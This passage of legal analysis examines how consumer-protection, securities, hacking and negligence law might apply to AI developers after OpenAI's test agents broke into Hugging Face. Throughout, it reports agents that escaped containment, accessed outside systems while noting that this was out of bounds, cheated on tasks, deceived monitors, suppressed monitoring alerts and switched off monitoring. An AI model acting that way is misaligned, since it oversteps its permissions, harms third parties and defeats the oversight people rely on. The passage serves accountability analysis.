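Suppose the veterinary practice chose its AI agent because the developer's website said that outside experts test every model before release, but nobody outside the company had tested this one. A regulator would first have to show that the statement was specific enough to be false. Courts generally ignore vague claims such as "We care deeply about safety", which lawyers call puffery. The regulator would then have to show that the statement was likely to mislead a reasonable customer. Courts judge the overall impression, so a correction on page 29 of a safety report may not cure a misleading introduction. The statement must also be material, or likely to affect what customers did. Here, the practice might have picked another supplier had it known the truth. If the regulator proves all this, it can ask a court to stop the company making the claim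 and, under some laws, to order refunds or penalties.

A company's statements about its current practices are easier to enforce than its promises about the future. A company that sincerely promises to pause at some threshold and later changes its mind did not mislead anyone when it made the promise, but it does mislead people if it leaves the promise on its website after deciding not to keep it. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its commitment to pause, so a deception suit over that change would be hard to bring.

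In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that a company's statements could count as commercial speech even if they did not advertise a product. Nike had used press releases and letters to defend the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court reasoned that Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. Nike settled before trial, so no court decided whether its claims were false. Like Nike, an AI developer might object that its safety framework or research blog post is not advertising, but a post about how it tests its models looks fairly similar to Nike's statements.

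### Deceptive, unfair, unlawful

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The veterinary example is a case of deception. A practice can also be unfair, even if the company never said anything about it. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Badly contained hacking tests fit parts of this definition well, since Hugging Face's users could not have avoided an attack by agents they had never heard of. But the FTC would have to prove substantial injury to those users, and OpenAI could cite the value of learning what its models can do.

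California's Unfair Competition Law has three categories:

- An "unlawful" practice is one that breaks some other law. The state borrows the violation and adds the remedies of the Unfair Competition Law to it.
- An "unfair" practice need not break any other law. Californian courts have used several tests for it, one of which weighs the harm to the victims against the usefulness of the practice.
- A "fraudulent" practice is one that is likely to deceive the public. Despite the name, the attorney general does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any customer lost money.

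The first category could matter a great deal for safety frameworks. A large developer that departs from its framework breaks S.B. 53, and the attorney general could argue that the violation is also an unlawful business practice. That would probably allow the state to seek an injunction, which S.B. 53's penalty section does not provide for.

The FTC has subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, but a subpoena only demands evidence. The commission would have to bring a separate case to accuse either company of breaking the law. Even if it won, it usually could not fine the company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. It could obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and then seek penalties if the company broke it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid nothing. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order. The FTC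 could likewise replace a developer's unenforceable framework with a binding order backed by serious penalties, though in Facebook's case the penalty came seven years after the order.

### What California alleges against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He sued in San Francisco on 16 November, naming the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit parent) and OpenAI Group PBC (the business) as defendants.

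In the first of the two claims, under the Unfair Competition Law, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by giving assurances that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) strong enough to contain them. As evidence, the state alleges that OpenAI's models "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also relies on the unauthorised access itself. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month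 before the attack on Hugging Face.

The claim about monitoring looks like the more promising part of the deception case. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. Much will depend on the company's exact words, since a statement that OpenAI monitors every test could be false, while a statement that it aims for strong oversight is closer to puffery. The state may also have trouble showing materiality, because someone who uses ChatGPT to plan dinners has little reason to care how the company isolates its experiments, though a hospital deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its records has much more.

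OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control, more than it had made public. International Business Times UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, but The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent can exceed its permissions without attacking anybody, so the count is of little use until OpenAI describes the individual cases. California alleges that OpenAI has refused to do so and answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

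California did not bring a separate claim for the penalties in S.B. 53, which is unsurprising because the state had said that the attack was not reportable under that law. It also did not sue for breach of contract, although Bonta had cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for binding security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, says that these commitments included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If OpenAI had bypassed that committee, the state could try to enforce the agreement without proving that anybody was misled, but a badly isolated test is less obviously a breach.

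OpenAI's alleged failure to follow its own internal policies would help show that the company's public statements about its safeguards were untrue, though the failure does not by itself violate the Unfair Competition Law.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with the problem. It had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. In September it had also published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promises to err on the side of transparency. Pusateri also complained that the suit singles out OpenAI, but this is a weak legal defence, because similar conduct by other companies would not excuse OpenAI's. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition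 Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed in November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants as well as OpenAI.

### What counts as one violation

California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, or $5,000 per violation with two named defendants. The total could range from trivial to enormous, depending on what the court counts as a violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
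|---|---|---|
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | about 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action that Hugging Face reconstructed | about 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading safety claim (an invented number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

Violations are counted by conduct in the first three rows and by deception in the last. Californian courts have no single formula for counting violations, but in advertising cases they have often counted customers or copies of a misleading statement. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation and counted items such as the misleading brochures the company had distributed. The appeal court struck out the penalties for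 sales conversations because the state had not proved what the sales staff said.

A law with a $2,500 penalty could cost OpenAI far more than S.B. 53, which allows $1 million per violation. The state would have to prove how many people each statement was likely to reach, and a judge can set a lower amount after considering how serious the conduct was, whether it was wilful, and the company's wealth. OpenAI would probably also challenge a $5 billion penalty for blog posts about testing under the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

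California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to calculate because internal hacking tests earn no direct revenue. The state could argue that OpenAI saved money by spending too little on containment, or that the tests helped it build models it later sold.

### An order to test safely

At the bottom of that range, OpenAI could pay the penalty and continue as before. An injunction would constrain it more, because a court could require OpenAI to disconnect its test machines from the internet, monitor every test throughout, and tell the state within days when an agent escapes. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and a judge can add fines until it complies. The order would also apply to tests of unreleased models, which the European Commission may be unable to regulate because of the EU's research exemption.

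Any injunction against OpenAI would have to be precise. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, Bonta said at the press conference that the state wanted an order ensuring that OpenAI develops and tests its models safely. "Safely" is too vague for a court to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeal court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order did not tell the company what to do or stop doing. The ruling does not bind California's courts, but they also expect an injunction to be clear. The state therefore needs to know which controls failed, and it says OpenAI is withholding that information.

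OpenAI could also argue that it has already fixed the problem. Courts grant injunctions to prevent future harm, so they may refuse one if the conduct is unlikely to happen again. In response, California can point to a disclosure OpenAI made in early October, more than two months after it began strengthening its safeguards. According to the Associated Press, the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

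### Is unsafe testing a public nuisance?

California's second claim, public nuisance, does not depend on anything OpenAI said. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and in California it must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples are blocked roads and polluted rivers. The usual remedy is abatement, which means removing the nuisance or paying for its removal.

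States have tried for decades to use public nuisance law against dangerous products, and have done better in settlement talks than in court. In the 1990s they included nuisance claims in their suits against tobacco companies. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the claim there, but in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, so few courts ruled on the theory.

State courts reached different results in the lead paint cases. Rhode Island won a jury verdict against paint manufacturers, but the state's Supreme Court reversed it in 2008 because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children. A California appeal court upheld liability in 2017, relying on evidence that three companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million.

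Opioid makers raised the same argument about control. Oklahoma's Supreme Court accepted it in 2021 and overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. A California state judge also ruled for opioid manufacturers that year. In 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco found the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for filling suspicious prescriptions without proper checks. Despite the manufacturers' wins, opioid companies have agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion.

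Several of these cases failed because the defendant had sold the product and no longer controlled it. OpenAI had not sold the agents in the hacking tests to anybody. It was running them in its own tests, could shut them down, and had chosen to remove some of their safeguards. In this respect the case is closer to one against a factory that leaks chemicals than to one against a company whose paint is on somebody else's wall.

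California has difficulty showing that enough people were affected. According to Reuters, the state alleges that OpenAI impeded Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organisations and services. But the known intrusions hit a fairly small number of organisations, and some of those, such as the Australian government, are far from California. The state therefore relies heavily on risk, arguing that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet. This argument has some precedent, since courts have sometimes treated explosives stored in a town as a nuisance before anything blew up. But the judge must decide how likely a serious attack is, with little evidence from outside OpenAI.

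The judge would also have to weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct. Developers test models for dangerous abilities partly because their safety frameworks require it, and if an order stopped all hacking tests, everyone would know less about what the models can do. California's complaint is about tests without adequate containment, which are much harder to justify.

### Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman

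On 1 June, seven weeks before the Hugging Face incident became known, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its case concerns customers' use of ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten claims: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction and OpenAI's profits from the conduct, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida filed a motion for an injunction in September.

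The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's marketing with what the state says ChatGPT does. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and promoted it for managing healthcare. Altman, the chief executive, compared one model to having a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket. Florida alleges that the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It also alleges that the chatbot gave a student information about guns and crowds before a fatal shooting at Florida State University.

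Materiality is much easier to show here than in California's case, since parents care whether a chatbot is safe for a child. Falsity may be harder to show, because "safe" can mean either that a product has protections or that it never causes harm, and OpenAI will presumably argue that it meant the first. The nuisance claim is also weaker than California's, because it concerns a product that other people use, as the failed opioid and lead paint cases did.

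Florida wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Under the usual rule in consumer cases, the state must show that an executive took part in the deception, or knew of it and had the authority to stop it. Florida alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and directed the company's safety policies. If proven, those allegations would be relevant to that test. The complaint also includes several pages on Altman's conduct at two earlier employers, which may damage his reputation but does not show what he decided about ChatGPT.

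When Florida sued OpenAI, the company did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. In October a bipartisan group of eight states brought similar suits, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

Other states are still gathering evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a joint inquiry in June, and OpenAI said it was cooperating. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told Altman to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A company that deletes relevant records after receiving such a letter can hardly claim that it did not expect a lawsuit. Alabama, one of the 15 states, then opened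 its own investigation, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports.

The coalition believes that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but the attack came from an internal test. States will need to get this distinction right, because a consumer law written for products companies sell may not fit an experiment as easily.

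### When the customers are shareholders

Securities law also punishes misleading statements, but it protects investors. It applies even to private companies when they sell shares. Once a developer is listed, as Anthropic has been since November 2026, many more investors can sue, and they can sue together.

Investors who bought shares issued under a prospectus can sue if it contained a material falsehood or left out something needed to make it accurate. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. For later statements, such as a new safety framework or a blog post about testing, they must usually prove that the company lied or was reckless, and that the share price fell when the truth came out. They do not each have to show that they read the statement, because courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects what the company has said publicly.

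A prospectus has to describe the main risks to the business, which for a company that sells AI agents include liability for what the agents do. Warning of a risk is not enough if it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned that security failures could occur when it allegedly knew that one had. A developer would have the same problem if it warned that its agents "could" break into other companies' systems without disclosing that they already had. Anthropic disclosed several such incidents before its shares began trading, which makes it harder for investors to claim that those incidents surprised them.

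A listed company must also report a material cybersecurity incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and data, so the company might not have to report an AI agent's attack on somebody else, even if it seriously harmed the victim.

Shareholders have more lawyers and money than most victims of an AI agent, and their suits can be very expensive for developers. But they can recover only if the share price falls. If investors do not care that a developer has ignored its safety framework, or expect it to make more money by doing so, securities law offers no remedy.

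## Hacking laws and the problem of intent

OpenAI accepts that its agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. A person who did the same would almost certainly face criminal charges, but the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, is poorly suited to the incident because Congress wrote it for people who intend to break in.

### What the federal law requires

For the Act's broadest offence, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information from a "protected" computer, which means practically any machine on the internet. Most of this would be easy to prove for the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face had not let the agents in and they downloaded four of its private code repositories.

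A prosecution would lack a person who intended the access. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant "was aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized". OpenAI says its staff did not trace the attack to Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after it ended.

Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests a way round this, since one of the Act's offences covers recklessly causing damage, which might seem to include a company that disabled safeguards while leaving a route to the internet. But recklessness in that offence applies only to the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that the defendant accessed the computer intentionally. The offence covers an intruder who breaks in on purpose and recklessly crashes the server.

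The Act lets a victim with at least $5,000 of losses bring a civil suit, but the victim has to prove the same state of mind. It also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face could reply that its complaint was about how OpenAI ran a test, not how it designed a product, but it would still need to find somebody who intended the intrusion.

### How a company acquires criminal intent

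A company has no mind of its own, so American courts attribute its employees' intent to it. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction because one of its managers had paid illegal rebates to customers. If an employee commits a crime in the course of the job, at least partly to benefit the company, the company is generally guilty too, even if its directors knew nothing about it.

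Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, applied this to OpenAI at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they "would read like a criminal indictment". The comparison is accurate about the conduct. The agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, which would be strong evidence of intent if a person had written it.

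But Ohm thinks it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a computer crime that no human intended, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Ohm was not arguing that OpenAI is guilty under present law. Courts have never treated software as an employee whose intentions belong to the company. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that a leading summary of American agency law classes a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. That makes it harder for a company to disown what its software does, but an instrument has no intent of its own, so any intent must be the user's.

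When somebody does direct the agent, the ordinary rules work. If the receptionist at the veterinary practice told the practice's agent to guess a rival's password and copy the price list, the receptionist would have intended the access, and the practice probably would have too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) covers the harder case in which a user sets a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it. The agent cannot have a guilty mind and the user did not have one, which leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Krook proposes filling part of this gap with strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm.

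A prosecutor could try to prove intent by combining what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court allowed a jury to treat a bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. One OpenAI team noticed agents on the internet in May, and staff found in July that agents had taken over an internal system. Together, these facts might show that the company knew its agents could escape, but not that anyone wanted them to enter Hugging Face's servers. Courts have been reluctant to find criminal intent by combining the states of mind of several employees who each had no such intent.

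### Does a repeated accident become a knowing one?

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway.

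Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first organisation whose agents did this could say it had not known they were capable of it. After several incidents, Kajunju said, it is hard to argue that the next organisation acted unknowingly.

This argument runs together several states of mind that the law keeps apart. Suppose that a single manager approved OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after staff had found agents in control of an internal system. The manager's guilt depends on what they believed at that moment:

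- If the manager was practically certain that agents would break into outside computers, that is knowledge.
- If the manager saw a serious and unjustified risk of this but decided to take it, that is recklessness. Calo's description is stricter than the usual definition and closer to knowledge.
- If the manager thought the repair had solved the problem, but a careful manager would have seen that it had not, that is negligence.

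Earlier incidents make the manager's belief that the repair worked less reasonable, so they help to prove negligence. If the manager knew about them and worried about another, they also help to prove recklessness. They rarely prove knowledge, because a manager who knows that an agent can escape may not know that it will.

An incident also counts as a warning only once the company knows about it. In May, an attack on the software registry RubyGems involved hundreds of packages, but outside researchers linked it to OpenAI's agents only later. The attack is therefore weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew in July.

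Kajunju's argument is stronger for a company that runs a very large number of tests. Anthropic found intrusions in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. If it repeated all those runs with the same models and the same open internet connection, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one intrusion would be about 99.75%. The company could be almost certain that some run would end in a break-in, even though a break-in would be very unlikely in any particular run.

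Courts have not settled whether this sort of statistical certainty counts as knowledge. Prosecutors do not charge carmakers with knowingly killing people, even though carmakers know that some of their cars will kill someone. But society accepts those deaths because it values having cars, whereas nobody benefits from a hacking test left connected to the internet by mistake. A developer that learned of such a fault and ran the same tests again without fixing it would be in serious legal trouble, but one that fixed it first, as Anthropic says it did, could fairly argue that the old odds no longer applied.

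Even then, the federal Act would probably be the wrong law. In 1986 Congress changed the mental element of the Act's main access offence from "knowingly" to "intentionally" to target people who clearly meant to enter somebody else's files. Kajunju's argument fits California's law better because its standard is still "knowingly".

### The LASST suit in California

On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant", the law's term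 for malicious code.

LASST has two theories of intent, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). One is that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face. To accept this, the court would have to treat an agent's knowledge as OpenAI's, which would be new. The other is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

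Wilful blindness is a substitute for knowledge. Under the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a US Supreme Court patent case, the defendant must have believed there was a high probability that something was true and deliberately avoided finding out. LASST points out that OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking, and Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports a further allegation that it then failed to supervise the agents carefully. LASST would need evidence of more than poor supervision, such as a message showing that an employee suspected agents were attacking outsiders and decided not to look.

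California's AB 316 bars OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST must still prove knowledge.

Hugging Face would have been the obvious plaintiff. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action at that time. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, then decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

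LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agents have hacked it. Only the owner or lessee of a computer or its data can sue under the computer access law, so LASST sued under the Unfair Competition Law, calling the hack an unlawful business practice. A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* quotes LASST as saying it was "required to divert resources from its normal activities" to educate regulators and the public about the attack.

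*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) lends this argument some support. The state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, provided the work was not preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI can answer that explaining the dangers of AI is LASST's normal activity, so LASST did not divert any staff time.

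Federal courts are less welcoming to such plaintiffs. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) summarises a Hawaii federal judge's ruling that an AI safety advocate lacked standing to seek an order keeping OpenAI's products out of the state until the company added safety measures.

LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, and to stop unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. It does not ask for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not offer private plaintiffs. The ban on knowing access may achieve little, because if agents escaped again and nobody at OpenAI knew, the company could say that it had not broken the order. An order to isolate test machines and watch them continuously would not depend on what anyone at OpenAI knew.

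OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI points to the technical report it published, its decision to slow development, and a model it held back for failing its safety standards. These are better arguments against an injunction than against liability for what happened in July. As of early December, public reports mentioned no ruling. In November, Whitmer also appeared as a lawyer for the four nonprofits, led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, that sued five developers under the same Unfair Competition Law.

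### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Chris Murphy (Democrat, Connecticut) want Congress to change the mental element itself. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October, would amend the federal hacking law. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its three main provisions:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an AI agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss.
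- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop either of them.

"Operator" here seems to mean whoever runs the agent, which could be a company that deploys it or a person who uses it. The phrase "recklessly causes" is a problem if it refers to the agent, since software cannot be reckless in the legal sense. Hawley put it more sensibly in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, saying that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

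The bill would change the rule for developers much more. A developer that "had reason to know" of a danger and failed to take reasonable precautions has been negligent, so the bill would make a form of negligence a crime. The table applies the three laws to the manager who approved restarting the tests, treating OpenAI as the developer.

| What the manager believed | Federal law now | California's access law | The bill's rule for developers |
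|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the agents to break into outside systems | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Practically certain that they would | Arguable | Probably liable | Liable |
| Saw a serious risk and took it | Not liable | Not liable without wilful blindness | Liable if safeguards were unreasonable |
| Missed a risk that a careful manager would have seen | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if safeguards were unreasonable |

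Frontier developers could hardly deny knowing what their agents can do. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking in February and Astra Critical in September, so a trial would mostly be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. If the company had skipped a safeguard listed in its safety framework, the framework would be useful evidence for the prosecution. Prosecutors could not use the bill to charge anyone for the July attack, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

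Murphy says the bill would force the heads of AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that this is like making a carmaker pay for a bank robbery because the robbers drove off in one of its cars. That objection is fair when a criminal misuses an agent that has sensible safeguards, but it does not fit the Hugging Face attack, which an agent carried out without a criminal directing it.

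RedState also thought the bill was unlikely to pass before the new Congress begins in January. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that some Republicans complain instead that the government is not enforcing existing laws. If Bailey and Calo are right, prosecutors have very little to enforce here under the hacking law.

### Deterrence and security research

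The bill would probably make developers more careful about decisions like the one OpenAI made on 7 July. A manager who might be prosecuted for restarting a test would want proof that the repair had worked, and would have a strong argument against colleagues in a hurry.

A law that made negligence a crime could also discourage developers from looking for intrusions. Anthropic found its intrusions by searching its own records. Under such a law, the company's lawyers might have advised against the search, or at least against publishing the results. Congress could reduce this risk by giving substantial credit to companies that promptly report an intrusion and tell the victim.

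Security researchers face more legal risk, because their work consists of making software attack systems. Many now use AI agents to find flaws that criminals might exploit. If a researcher's agent strayed from the system it had permission to test into a neighbouring one, the researcher could be considered a reckless operator. The author of a free hacking tool certainly has "reason to know" what it can do. Outside evaluators face a similar problem when they test a model's abilities with its refusals switched off.

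Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy, which Bailey helped develop, of not prosecuting good-faith security research. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so it would not stop a state attorney general from suing under the bill, or a company embarrassed by a researcher's findings from bringing a civil claim.

Congress could keep most of the deterrence while discouraging less research. It could reserve prison for people who knowingly took a serious risk, and leave negligence to civil suits. It could also protect anyone who tests an agent in an isolated environment, monitors it throughout and stops when it escapes. OpenAI would have had trouble claiming that protection in July, since it discovered the attack only about a week after it ended.

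## Negligence and product liability claims by people who are harmed

The hacking laws do not cover a manager who carelessly believes that a dangerous test is safe to restart. A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove that kind of carelessness. Hugging Face declined to sue in July, so these rules are now being tested in court mostly by individuals and families who say that a chatbot caused an injury or a death.

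### Who owes a duty to whom

Anyone whose activities create a risk of physical harm to others generally has a duty to take reasonable care. The duty is less certain when the loss is only financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court denied compensation to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the area, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' property. Hugging Face could argue that agents running code on its machines had interfered with its property. OpenAI could respond that the cost of investigating the attack and replacing credentials was a purely financial loss.

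A safety framework helps to establish a duty because courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer with a threshold for models that can hack well-defended systems without human help can hardly claim that it did not foresee such an attack. Publishing a framework may also create a duty. Someone who takes on a task for other people's protection, such as inspecting a lift, can be liable for doing it badly if those people relied on it or if the bad work increased the danger. But few victims of an AI agent will have heard of a framework, let alone relied on one.

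The law does not usually require a company to protect strangers from its customers' crimes. One exception comes from *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI told a federal court in November that it should not have to meet that standard in the suits over a mass shooting in Canada. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, the company said it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument is slightly harder to make for a developer whose framework promises to monitor for misuse, though such monitoring is mainly meant to catch people who are building weapons or hacking.

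### How a framework can prove carelessness

Hugging Face would next have to show that OpenAI breached its duty. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this would be difficult. He argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that relaxing the models' safeguards was not clearly unreasonable, given the benefits of testing a less constrained model. Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in training or containing a frontier model, and the developer holds the evidence. Weil wrote this in the week OpenAI came forward, and does not discuss the warnings the company had already received. Restarting the tests on 7 July despite those warnings looks much more careless than relaxing the safeguards.

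Other developers' frameworks can serve as evidence of industry custom. If most companies isolate their hacking tests from the internet and one does not, a jury may well conclude that it was careless. But a whole industry can be careless, as in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where a federal appeal court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm that a radio would have warned them about, although few tugs carried radios. Frontier developers are in a similar position. Stelling and colleagues scored most of their frameworks poorly, so matching competitors is weak evidence that a company took reasonable care.

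A developer's own framework is evidence of what it thought prudent. If OpenAI's experts wrote that a control was necessary, its lawyers will struggle to convince a jury that it wasn't. Courts generally let juries hear such evidence, but they do not treat a company's rules as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped in a puddle at a store in Indiana, and the trial judge told the jury that the store's safety manual tended to show what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does and should not be penalised for doing so.

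Vague wording in a safety framework protects a developer less against these claims than against a regulator. Hugging Face would not need to prove that OpenAI broke its framework. It could use the document to show that OpenAI knew about a danger and a way to reduce it. However, it could not rely on changes OpenAI made to the framework after July. American courts do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to later safety improvements, since that would discourage people from making them.

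A framework matters most in a negligence case if a statute requires the developer to follow it. Under negligence per se, breaking a safety law counts as carelessness in itself. In California, a violation creates a presumption of carelessness, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. S.B. 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so a plaintiff could argue that a developer that broke its framework should be presumed careless.

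Only the attorney general can sue for S.B. 53's penalties, but that does not rule out an ordinary negligence suit that borrows the statute as the standard of care. The statute must have been designed to prevent the kind of event that happened and to protect people like the plaintiff. Suppose a developer skips a containment measure that its framework requires, and its agents then shut down several hospitals, killing 60 people. The families would have a good argument because S.B. 53 addresses that sort of catastrophe. Someone whose dog died because an agent misprinted a label would have almost no argument, because the statute was not designed to prevent that kind of harm.

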